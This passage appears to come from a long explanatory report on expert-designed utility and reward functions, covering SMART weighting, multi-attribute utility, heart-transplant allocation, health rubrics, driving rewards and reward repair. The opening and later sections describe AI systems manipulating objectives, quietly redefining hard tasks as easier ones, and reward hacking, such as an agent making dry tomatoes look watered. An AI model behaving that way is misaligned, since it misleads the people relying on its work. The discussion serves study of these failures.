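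They acknowledge that this lets the AI manipulate the objective, and note that language models have sometimes redefined a task they could not do as an easier one. As safeguards, they suggest that the user's preferences should prevail in any conflict and that a separate monitor should alert the expert to changes the AI did not clearly communicate. The monitor would not help much if the AI openly persuaded the expert to want something easier.

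These writers disagree about how much of the function to design. The grid engineers described earlier set the weights by hand, while others work with experts to list the objectives but try to measure the weights.

### Choosing objectives and weights

Edwards turned his proposal into a procedure called SMART, the simple multi-attribute rating technique. A set of course notes, *Multiple Attribute Method for Decision Making*, lists its ten steps:

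1. Decide whose utility the function should represent.
2. Identify the problem and the alternatives.
3. List the outcomes to evaluate, or the actions if their outcomes are uncertain.
4. List the goals. Eight is plenty and fifteen is too many.
5. Rank the goals by importance, using a group discussion.
6. Rate how important each goal is compared with the others.
7. Rescale the ratings so that they add up to 100.
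8. Score each alternative on each goal.
9. Multiply each score by the goal's weight and add up the results.
10. Decide.

Suppose the three operators agree on four goals and on a plausible range for each. The worst end of each range scores 0, the best end scores 100, and scores change linearly in between. Equipment wear has no obvious unit, so a maintenance engineer rates it directly.

| Goal | Range, worst to best | Switching | Redispatch | Curtailment |
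|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blackout risk | 10% to 0% | 50 (5%) | 90 (1%) | 100 (0%) |
| Low cost to the grid company | €50,000 to €0 | 100 (€0) | 60 (€20,000) | 100 (€0) |
| Little lost production | 8 hours to 0 | 100 (0 hours) | 100 (0 hours) | 50 (4 hours) |
| Little equipment wear | Engineer's rating | 40 | 100 | 100 |

Each operator then divides 100 points of weight among the goals. With Bram's weights, for example, the score for switching is 0.4 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 74.

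| | Anna | Bram | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight: blackout risk | 15 | 40 | 70 |
| Weight: cost | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Weight: lost production | 40 | 30 | 15 |
| Weight: equipment wear | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Score: switching | **89.5** | 74 | 62 |
| Score: redispatch | 82.5 | **88** | 89 |
| Score: curtailment | 80 | 85 | **92.5** |

The operators still want different remedies, but they can now see that this is only because they disagree about four weights. They agree on every fact in the first table.

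A weight only has meaning relative to its range. Suppose the group decides that a 10% blackout risk is unrealistic and shortens that range to 5%. Switching now scores 0 for blackout risk, redispatch 80 and curtailment 100. If Bram keeps his old weights, curtailment now beats redispatch by 85 to 84, although he has not changed his mind. Asking him whether safety is "more important" than cost is therefore too vague. A better question is whether he cares more about reducing the risk from 10% to zero or the cost from €50,000 to zero, and by how much.

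Before using the function, the group should vary the weights to see whether the ranking changes. If the company averages the three sets of weights, redispatch scores 86.5 and curtailment 85.8, but moving two points of weight from lost production to blackout risk puts curtailment first. The assistant should present such a result as a near tie. The group should also run the function on last winter's overloads and show the operators where it would have departed from their decisions. Some departures will reveal a missing goal, such as the time it takes to phone a generator, which the group can add. But where the operators decided poorly, changing the function to match them would copy the mistake.

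### Risk attitudes and independence

SMART's straight lines leave out attitudes to risk. In a 1976 textbook, the decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out a more demanding method that uses lotteries like those in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. To measure Anna's utility for cost, an analyst might ask her to choose between paying €30,000 for certain and tossing a coin between paying nothing and paying €50,000. If she is indifferent, paying €30,000 has a utility of 0.5 on a scale from 0 (paying €50,000) to 1 (paying nothing). The straight line would give it 0.4. Her indifference would mean she is risk-averse, since she would pay €5,000 more than the gamble's average cost to avoid the uncertainty.

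A separate utility curve for cost only makes sense if the expert's answer about cost doesn't depend on the other goals. The analyst can check by asking her again, first assuming a blackout risk of zero and then a risk of 10%. If her answer changes, cost has no utility curve of its own, and the group has to redefine the goals or use a more complicated formula.

The analyst also needs to know how the goals combine. Let k_j be the utility of an outcome that is best on goal *j* and worst on every other goal. Anna can reveal it by saying what chance of getting the best result on everything, with the worst on everything otherwise, would be just as good. If her answers pass the independence tests, her overall utility is

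U = (1/K) × [ (1 + K k₁U₁)(1 + K k₂U₂) … (1 + K k_JU_J) − 1 ],

where U_j is her utility for goal *j* alone and K satisfies 1 + K = (1 + K k₁)(1 + K k₂) … (1 + K k_J). If the k values add up to 1, K is zero and the formula becomes a weighted sum.

Suppose two lines supply a hospital and either one is nearly enough. Keeping either line alone might then have a utility of 0.9. This gives K ≈ −0.99 and U = 0.9U₁ + 0.9U₂ − 0.8U₁U₂, so keeping both lines has a utility of 1. A weighted sum that treated the lines equally would give one line a utility of only 0.5. An AI maximizing that sum would make a terrible choice for the hospital, taking a 60% chance of keeping both lines and a 40% chance of losing both over keeping one for certain.

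The lottery method takes more of people's time than SMART, but it can handle long lists of goals. In *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney assessed utility functions for members of a consulting firm, with ten attributes covering their personal, professional and financial goals.

Experts can also build their own attitude to risk into a system without noticing. Thurston and Tian (1991), in *A Method for Integrating Utility Analysis into an Expert System*, found this in a program that recommended materials for car bumpers. Its rules came from technical publications and from interviews with bumper engineers and material manufacturers. Some rules were technical, such as which materials a factory could produce in time. Others made assumptions about what the user would want, for example that a mass producer would never risk a new design with uncertain costs.

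Thurston and Tian kept the technical rules and replaced the others with a utility function that each user supplied by answering lottery questions. Users could also enter the lowest, highest and most likely value of an uncertain cost, which the program turned into a probability distribution. They then compared the two versions for a truck:

- **A typical, risk-averse truck designer** got the same recommendation from both, a plain stamped-steel bumper.
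- **A designer with much less aversion to risk** got the steel beam with a plastic cover and a foam energy absorber. By this designer's own utility function, that bumper scored 0.80 and the plain one 0.64.

The second designer's gain is expected, because the new program picks whatever scores highest on that function. The example is more useful for showing how to divide the work. Engineers know which bumpers are feasible, but they have no special authority over how much financial risk a manufacturer should take. Likewise, a protection engineer in the control room can say how likely a blackout is without deciding how much the company should pay to prevent one.

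### Disagreements about facts and about weights

SMART treats these two kinds of judgement differently. According to the course notes, if experts give moderately different scores in step 8, the group can discard the outliers and rely on the best available experts. Disagreement over the weights in steps 5 and 6 is a conflict of values, which expertise does not settle. The decision-maker or a well-chosen representative should choose the weights. If nobody does, the group has to complete the analysis with each set of weights and compare the results.

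If Bram thinks switching carries a 2% risk of a blackout and Carla thinks 8%, they should look at the forecasts and the record of past switches. But if they agree the risk is 5%, and Bram gives it 40 points while Carla gives it 70, better forecasts won't settle their disagreement. The method can't always separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values, because an expert who dislikes an option may score it harshly on everything.

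Gardiner and Edwards published a test of SMART in 1975. A group judged 15 hypothetical applications to build on the California coast, and each member had placed themselves on a scale from conservation to development. The conservation and development camps disagreed modestly about the ranking when they judged the applications intuitively, but agreed substantially when they used SMART. According to the notes, this is because intuitive judgements focus on the issues people feel most strongly about, while SMART makes them consider other issues as well.

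Part of this agreement may come from the arithmetic alone. If two people disagree completely about a goal that carries 20% of the weight and agree about the rest, their totals can differ by at most 20 points out of 100. Adding goals that nobody disputes will bring any two rankings closer together, even if the dispute is as important as before. According to the notes, SMART doesn't resolve the most contentious points. The extra goals can still help, because they give each side something to trade.

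Experts who want different results may also agree on the limits. The three operators of the meat-substitute machine ended up with different optimal settings, but Erarslan and colleagues report that all three accepted the same fixed values for some settings and the same permitted ranges for the rest. A designed utility function could include those limits as firm rules and let each operator choose within them.

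Designers can also keep the weights as ranges. *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (Chen, Boggess and colleagues, 2021) does this because different people, or different ways of questioning the same person, yield different weights. In one example, a rescue robot has to keep its route short while avoiding fires, and the weight on distance may lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5. For each situation, the software finds a set of permitted actions, any of which keeps the robot's expected distance and fire risk between the extremes that the acceptable weights produce. If debris blocks one street, the robot can use another permitted one. In an online study of 100 people, participants found these sets of options more informative and satisfying than a single plan.

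In the control room, redispatch scores higher than switching under Bram's weights, Carla's weights and every mixture of the two. An assistant that had to satisfy only Bram and Carla could therefore discard switching and show them the other remedies. If it also had to satisfy Anna, it couldn't discard any remedy, because each one is somebody's favourite.

### Why the function needs structure

Designers use a weighted sum, crude as it looks, because finding out how people rank complete outcomes can take too many questions. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) proved in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of objectives if all we know is that people never object to an improvement in any objective.

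Suppose each outcome does equally well on exactly half of the objectives and scores zero on the rest. Any two of these outcomes each beat the other on some objective, so we can't tell which one a person likes just from knowing that more is better. There are 20 such outcomes with six objectives and 184,756 with twenty, and a person might like any subset of them. Finding an outcome that two people both like may take an amount of information roughly proportional to the number of outcomes. Asking someone to compare two outcomes and answer "A", "B" or "too close to call" provides at most 1.58 bits.

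The theorem is about the worst case and about finding the exact optimum. It matters little for small problems, since asking about 20 outcomes is easy. When there are many objectives, it is a good reason to assume some structure, but that structure need not be a weighted sum. Zilberstein and colleagues chose a weighted sum because it is the standard form and its weights are easy to interpret.

When the utility function is a weighted sum of objectives, each answer rules out many possible weights. Suppose there are two objectives with weights *w* and 1 − *w*, and a person prefers an outcome scoring (0.8, 0.6) to one scoring (0.6, 0.8). Then 0.8*w* + 0.6(1 − *w*) is greater than 0.6*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*), so *w* must be above 0.5. The next question can split the remaining range at 0.75, and ten such questions in total narrow the range of possible weights to about a thousandth of its original size.

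With six objectives, narrowing the possible weights this way works well at first but can stall. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore switch to a second phase after at most 30 questions if the weights are still too uncertain. The software starts with millions of candidate outcomes, removes those that the earlier answers rule out, and asks the person to compare a small random sample of the rest. It uses the resulting order to rule out many other candidates, and repeats the process until one remains. In simulations, the combined method needed nearly as few questions as the most efficient existing algorithm and made 30% smaller errors when the answers were noisy.

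### Weights for heart transplants

The researchers applied the method to the allocation of donor hearts in the United States. Experts designed the current policy, which sorts adult patients into 68 priority tiers by medical urgency, blood type and distance, without a utility function. A newer system, already used for lungs, scores patients with a weighted sum. To set its weights, participants compare patient attributes, such as blood type and distance, and say which should matter more.

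Zilberstein and colleagues object that this asks people about the means instead of the ends. Few people can predict how a higher weight on distance would affect the number of deaths, so the researchers asked about results. One screen showed a policy with 0.7 more life years per heart and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities.

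The researchers chose six objectives with the help of clinical experts, but the weights came from 26 volunteers in academic communities, more than half of whom had doctorates. The volunteers answered about 40 questions each on average, and the researchers averaged their weights. Another 22 people started but dropped out.

| Objective | Range | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
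| Life years gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival of waiting patients who get no transplant | 50% to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 40% to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for biologically hard-to-match patients | 20% to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplant rate for disadvantaged communities | 20% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
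| Distance each heart travels | 1,000 to 0 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

These numbers make the trade-offs explicit. One extra life year per heart adds 0.37 / 17 = 0.022 to the utility, and one percentage point of waiting-list survival adds 0.28 / 50 = 0.0056. A life year therefore counts as much as about four percentage points of survival. A surgeon or a patient can judge whether that is right, and the large standard deviations show that the participants themselves would often have disagreed with it.

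To test the weighted sum, the researchers asked each participant ten more questions. Participants' own functions predicted 75.8% of their answers, or 80% after excluding those where the participant found the options too close to call. The researchers also gave language models the participants' answers and written explanations, in case these revealed a preference that a weighted sum would miss. For the 13 people who wrote explanations, the weighted sum was right 82.3% of the time and the best language model 79.2%. The difference is only four answers out of 130, so it is weak evidence that people's values are linear, but it suggests that using a weighted sum lost little accuracy.

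The researchers then used hindsight to work out the best allocation of hearts for January to March 2019, and trained a neural network to imitate it. The table compares policies in a simulation of the rest of that year, using real patient and donor records.

| | Current policy | Maximise life years only | New policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
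| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Average utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best possible utility | 66% | 92% | 95% | 100% |

The new policy does better than the current one on everything except distance. But giving each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years achieves about nine-tenths of the improvement in utility. The elicited weights mainly add fairness. Compared with the life-years rule, they raise the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities by more than five percentage points and reduce the life years gained per heart by about a tenth of a year.

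The 95% figure measures how well the policy performs under the averaged function, so it can't show that the function is right. Averaging also requires putting everybody's weights on a common scale, which is a moral choice, as it was with Carla's dread of blackouts. Zilberstein and colleagues note that the weights could be combined in other ways. Patients and transplant staff might also choose different weights than a group of academics would.

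### Penalising losses more than rewarding gains

A weighted sum lets a large gain on one objective pay for a serious loss on another. The opposite extreme is a maximin rule, which judges an action only by its worst objective and would reject any gain that made that objective even slightly worse. Smith and colleagues looked for a compromise. Their main proposal, split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA), transforms the score *x* on each objective before adding up the results:

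- f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0
- f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

Under SFELLA, each extra unit of gain adds less than the one before, while each extra unit of loss subtracts more. Suppose one action scores 3 on output and −1 on safety, and another scores 1 and 0. The first has the higher plain sum, 2 to 1. SFELLA gives the first 1.39 − 1.72 = −0.33 and the second 0.69 + 0 = 0.69, so it ranks the more cautious action higher.

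This result depends on the units and on where zero is set. If the designers measured both objectives in units ten times larger, the scores would be (0.3, −0.1) and (0.1, 0). The SFELLA totals would then be 0.16 and 0.10, putting the first action ahead. Adding 2 to both original safety scores would also put it ahead, by 2.08 to 1.79. In the control room, the operators would have to agree on how large a loss counts as 1 and on whether zero means a normal evening or what happens if nobody acts. Their answers would determine how cautious the assistant was. Smith and colleagues included a scaling factor for each objective in their general formula but left it at 1 in their experiments.

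They tested SFELLA in 2021 on four small grid worlds from earlier research. These were toy problems even then:

- **BreakableBottles:** the agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop one if it carries two. Dropped bottles break.
- **UnbreakableBottles:** the same task, but the agent can pick up the bottles it drops.
- **Doors:** the agent can take a short cut through doors, and should close them behind it.
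- **Sokoban:** the agent has to move a box to reach its goal, and should not push the box into a corner, where it would be stuck.

In each world the agent had a performance objective, such as delivering bottles, and an "alignment" objective, such as not leaving any on the floor. The researchers compared SFELLA with a plain sum and with the best method from the earlier research, which first brings the alignment objective up to a threshold and then maximises performance. The table shows average scores during 5,000 rounds of learning, repeated 100 times.

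| | SFELLA | Threshold method | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | **6.54** | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | **28.76** |
| Doors | **4.38** | 3.87 | −0.47 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | **10.76** | −14.97 |

SFELLA's clearest success was in BreakableBottles. The threshold method was slow to learn to deliver bottles while it prioritized the alignment objective, whereas SFELLA gave some weight to both objectives from the start. By the end of training, the best of the new functions performed about as well as the threshold method. SFELLA's early advantage also disappeared when the researchers applied the formula to each reward as it arrived instead of to the agent's running estimates of future reward.

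SFELLA failed badly in Sokoban. When the researchers multiplied the alignment objective by ten, SFELLA's score rose to 10.92, slightly above the threshold method's 10.72, but multiplying by a hundred instead lowered it to 3.76. The failure may therefore come from the scale rather than the formula. That is little help to a designer, who has to choose the scale before seeing the results.

Even the scores in the table depend on a choice of weights. One unit of the alignment objective counts the same as 10 to 50 units of performance, depending on the world. These weights came from the earlier research, and Smith and colleagues describe them as arbitrary. With other weights, a different method might have scored highest.

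### Rubrics for language models

Experts now also write utility functions for language models as rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging an answer, with points for each. A well-known example is HealthBench, a test of how well language models answer health questions that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians wrote its criteria, each worth from −10 to +10 points. A grader, usually another language model, decides which criteria an answer meets and adds up the points. Developers can also use the total as a reward in training, so that the model learns from written standards instead of labellers' overall impressions.

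A rubric is a weighted sum in which every score is 0 or 1, so it has the same weakness as other weighted sums when criteria interact. Suppose a patient describes symptoms of a heart attack, and the rubric gives 10 points for advising an ambulance, 4 for explaining the symptoms clearly, 4 for asking about medicines and −8 for suggesting that the patient wait at home. An answer that only says to call an ambulance scores 10 out of 18. An answer that meets all four criteria also scores 10, although it tells the patient both to call an ambulance and to wait at home. A criterion for contradictory advice would fix this, but the physicians would have to think of it in advance.

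Breaking a judgement into small yes-or-no criteria can make grading more reliable. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes such a rubric for AI health assistants, with the criteria arranged in a tree. An automated grader and six experts who had not helped create the rubric graded the same answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected from chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.787 with the detailed rubric and 0.431 with an existing method that judged answers against general principles. If graders marked half of the criteria as met, these values would mean agreement on about 89% and 72% of the criteria.

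Whether a machine can apply a rubric as experts would is a separate question from whether experts agree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined how physicians judged whether answers met HealthBench's criteria. Differences between physicians and between criteria explained little of the variation in the physicians' judgements, and 81.8% remained unexplained even when the analysis allowed for individual physicians reading particular criteria in their own way.

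We can't tell from the data what caused the rest. Exactly two physicians graded the answer in 94.1% of cases, so most disagreements had no majority, and no physician graded the same case twice. As with the labellers who compared AI answers, we therefore don't know whether two physicians held different standards or whether each might have answered differently on another day. The physicians also only marked criteria as met or not met, so we don't know whether they would have given each criterion the same number of points.

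## How well expert-designed utility functions work

A designed function can be useful even when its weights are only roughly right. Crude formulas often predict outcomes better than people judging case by case. But functions written for a machine to optimise have a much worse record.

### Crude formulas that beat judges

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares several ways of predicting an outcome from the same facts about each person. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction.

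| Outcome, and who predicted it | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (clinical psychologists) | 0.28 | 0.30 | **0.34** | **0.46** |
| Students' grades (Illinois graduate students) | 0.33 | 0.51 | **0.60** | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (Oregon graduate students) | 0.37 | 0.51 | **0.60** | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings (admissions committee) | 0.19 | 0.39 | **0.48** | 0.38 |

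Every formula here is a weighted sum. The researchers first put the variables on a common scale and decided whether a higher value of each was good or bad, so that higher test scores always counted in a student's favour. Even with random weights, the formulas did better than the judges. The committee's figure is the weakest evidence, because it covers only 23 of the 111 students.

Dawes explains that people are good at choosing which facts matter but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and rated overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula based on the recorded features did.

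Getting the weights exactly right matters less. If X and Y are unrelated, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Fitted weights need about 15 to 20 cases per variable before they predict better than equal weights. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's similar conclusion that equal weights are likely to predict new cases as accurately as fitted ones.

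A simple formula can also settle a policy dispute. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties and minority groups objected. Two researchers asked the policymakers for their goals, which were to stop attackers, limit injury and protect bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each goal. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the goals, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better and injured people less than the police's existing one, and all sides accepted it.

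### Why good predictions are not enough

Dawes's formulas ranked cases that nobody had chosen for their high scores. An AI that optimises a formula searches for the highest-scoring cases, which may be unlike any in the data. For example, Dawes reports that the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments correctly sorted 40 of 42 couples into happy and unhappy. But a couple trying to maximise this number could stop discussing anything they disagreed about, which would raise their score even if the marriage got worse. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) identifies this problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

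Optimisation can also make the weights matter more. Suppose an AI can divide 100 units of effort between X and Y. If it maximises X + 2Y, it will put everything into Y. If the correct function is 2X + Y, that choice scores 100 when 200 was possible. Dawes's finding that weights hardly matter holds when the variables are unrelated or tend to rise together, but a fixed budget forces one to fall as the other rises.

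In Denver, the formula only had to choose from a list of existing bullets, and all but eight were worse overall than some other bullet. With any sensible weights, it would have picked one of those eight. A control-room assistant that ranks three standard remedies has a similarly limited choice, unlike one that searches thousands of switching plans.

### Driving rewards that favour crashing

Knox and colleagues looked for basic errors in the reward functions of 19 research papers on self-driving cars, ten of which they studied in detail. One of their checks compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the crash a higher score.

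A utility function that rewards progress can score a crash above staying parked. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the example of a car that gets +1 for each stretch of road and −1 for a crash. A car that covers four stretches and then crashes scores 3, while a parked car scores 0.

A second check is to calculate how frequent crashes must be before a function ranks staying parked above driving. Suppose a completed trip scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Driving then breaks even at five completed trips per crash. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 km. To move the break-even point to one crash every 100,000 km, the crash penalty would have to be about 100,000 points.

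None of the nine functions required the car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues estimate for such drivers. Real-world safety matters for all but one of the nine, which was for a racing video game.

A designer might reply that a car with a huge crash penalty would learn to stay parked and never get any practice. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty during training and raising it to its proper value as the car improves, so that the final function would still penalize crashes correctly.

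The operators could run this check on the weights they chose in the previous section. If the straight lines continue beyond the original ranges, then under Anna's weights a blackout that is certain to happen is no worse than spending €187,500. The figure is €1 million for Bram and €3.5 million for Carla. Anna may well decide that her figure is too low once she sees it.

The reward function in 13 of the 19 papers also favoured habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Potential shaping, described earlier, can guide learning without changing which policy is best. Knox and colleagues studied eight papers with such rewards in detail, and none discussed a safeguard of this kind.

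### Designing by trial and error

Designers usually write a reward function, train a system on it, look at the results and adjust the function. All eight groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found the same for 92% of 24 practitioners surveyed, and tested how well the method works.

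The experiment uses a small simulated world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's true goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A designer assigns a reward to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The researchers first tested 5,196 reward functions under different training settings. How well a function worked under one setting barely predicted how well it worked under another. When they changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, the rankings of the functions under the two values had a correlation of 0.07. With one function, agents spent a total of about 13,000 training steps without hunger at 0.99 and about 94,000 at 0.8. A designer who adjusts a function until training succeeds may therefore be fitting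 it to the training method.

Thirty people with experience in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, had an hour to design a reward function and choose a training method. Sixteen of them (53%) submitted a function whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout, usually when food and water were far apart.

Most participants ranked the four conditions by how good they seemed, forgetting that rewards add up over time. One gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to drink forever and never eat. An agent that does this collects 0.3 at nearly every step, while one that goes for food risks getting thirsty and losing a point per step on the way back to the water.

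Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their functions, meaning they had tried an earlier one that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the threshold for "clearly better" was an average of only four steps per 200-step run. The participants also knew that the researchers would judge each function with the training method its designer had chosen, so they had no reason to make it work with other methods.

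The failures to express the task are more serious because even a perfect training method would not fix them. This was only one toy task, but its true goal was easy to state and each function contained just four numbers, whereas most real tasks offer more ways to go wrong.

### What happens to whatever the function omits

Even a careful designer may leave something out because it is difficult to measure. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that, under certain conditions, such an omission eventually makes optimisation harmful, however good the rest of the function is.

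Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. With illustrative starting values, this is what happens:

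| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| Later still | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | **14.14** | 14.14 |

At first the proxy and true utility rise together, because revenue and engagement start out too low. Past the midpoint, further increases in the proxy lower true utility. The last 0.14 increase in the proxy lowers it by nearly 2 points.

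The final row follows because the system can increase the proxy as long as well-being or diversity is above its minimum. Lowering either one slightly frees some attention, which the system can use to raise revenue. The system can therefore settle only when everything the designers omitted is at its minimum.

Here the minimum is zero, so the damage is limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimisation will eventually push true utility below any level we name. Their result depends on several assumptions:

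- People want more of every attribute, and all the attributes compete for the same limited resources.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every utility level, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set.)
- The proxy never changes, and the system keeps optimising it as far as it can go.

The second assumption usually holds when returns diminish or costs rise. It fails if two attributes are equally valuable and the system can always trade a unit of one for a unit of the other, because then even an extreme trade does no harm. In the control room, a system that can rearrange the whole grid comes closer to meeting these conditions than one that can only recommend a standard remedy.

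The theorem covers attributes that the function leaves out completely. If the designers in the example give diversity and well-being a fifth of their proper weight, true utility ends at 16.6, slightly above where it started. With half the proper weight, it ends at 19.0. As with Dawes's formulas, including the right variables matters more here than weighting them correctly.

### Limiting how far the system optimises

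The recommendation system would do best if it stopped halfway, but its designers can't measure true utility directly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two kinds of limit that don't require this measurement.

The designers could forbid the system from changing anything the proxy omits. Any gain in the proxy would then raise true utility, but the rule may prevent all gains. In the table, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 makes it impossible to raise revenue or engagement, so true utility stays at 16. The system would also have to identify everything it must not change, including things the designers forgot to mention.

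Alternatively, the designers could keep revising the proxy so that it contains the attributes that would benefit most from extra resources at the time. They would begin with revenue and engagement, and stop the system when no attribute deserved more resources than another. This guarantees improvement if the system wastes nothing, changes the world little between reviews and doesn't interfere with the revisions. People would still have to notice when well-being was suffering, even though it was left out of the original proxy because it is so difficult to measure.

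### Treating the written function as evidence

A system could also allow for the possibility that its designers forgot something. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. They assume that designers choose a function because it produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind:

P(written function | intended function) ∝ exp(βV).

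V is the value that the intended function assigns to the behaviour the written function produces in those situations. As in the noisy-choice formula, a larger β means fewer mistakes, but here the designers make them.

Suppose the operators tested their function only on overloads that didn't affect a hospital. Functions that penalise cutting off a hospital by 0, 50 or 100 points would all have led to the same behaviour in those tests, so the assistant should consider them equally likely. Later, a plan that cuts off a hospital scores 90 under the written function, and a plan that doesn't scores 80. An assistant that took the function literally would choose the first plan. One that judged each plan by its worst plausible score would choose the second, because a 100-point penalty could bring the first plan's score down to −10.

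Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on a simulated robot whose designer had planned for grass and dirt but not lava. A robot that followed the written reward literally often drove into the lava. One that used inverse reward design and assumed the worst reliably avoided it when its sensors could tell the terrains apart. Both robots did worse when the reward came from a terrain classifier trained without lava. The classifier sometimes mislabelled lava as the destination, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot's inference became harder because it had to use raw sensor readings to work out which rewards would match behaviour planned with the classifier's labels.

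A robot that assumes the worst avoids everything new, even a pot of gold. It also needs a reference point. If staying put counts as zero under every plausible function, the robot will move only when moving is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask its designers questions.

Booth and colleagues see their study as support for this approach, because many participants wrote functions that worked in some layouts and failed in others. But five of the 30 participants wrote functions that failed even in the easier layouts. A system that assumed those five had got the easier layouts right would draw the wrong conclusions about what they wanted.

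### Correcting a function with feedback

People can often recognise bad behaviour that they failed to rule out in advance. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such judgements to correct a written reward. They tested their method on four simulated tasks with known flaws:

| Task | Flaw in the written reward | Resulting behaviour |
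|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low |
| Insulin doses | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Self-driving cars block a slip road so that others can't join |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | The agent makes dry tomatoes look watered |

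The method adds a learned correction to the written reward. Each round, it trains a policy on the current reward, collects judgments of whether that policy or a reference policy behaves better, and adjusts the correction to fit those judgments. The reference policy might, for example, imitate a few human examples. The method is designed to leave the written reward unchanged where it already ranks a pair correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, the method favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour, because written rewards usually fail by scoring bad behaviour too highly.

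The repaired rewards matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks. After two rounds of corrections, they were well ahead of rewards learned from scratch on three tasks and matched them on the traffic task. They also did better than keeping the flawed reward and penalising the system for straying from the reference policy, which works only if that policy is already good. Repair did well even with a random reference policy.

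However, these tests simulated people with programs that answered according to the true reward, with some random errors. Real operators might share the designers' blind spots or disagree with each other. Repair also didn't make every function safe to optimise indefinitely. When the researchers trained longer on the repaired insulin reward, performance eventually got worse.

### Designed and learned rewards on the same task

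Few studies compare designed, learned and mixed rewards directly. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) does so using a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. The reward is a weighted sum of eight quantities. Eleven practitioners tried to find weights that matched one expert's preferences between pairs of landings, and six of them also saw a running score of how close the match was.

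| Source of the weights | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|
| Practitioners without the agreement score | 20% |
| Practitioners with the agreement score | 63% |
| Learned with the standard method | 50% |
| Learned by maximising a version of the agreement score | 70% |
| The simulator's original reward | **100%** |

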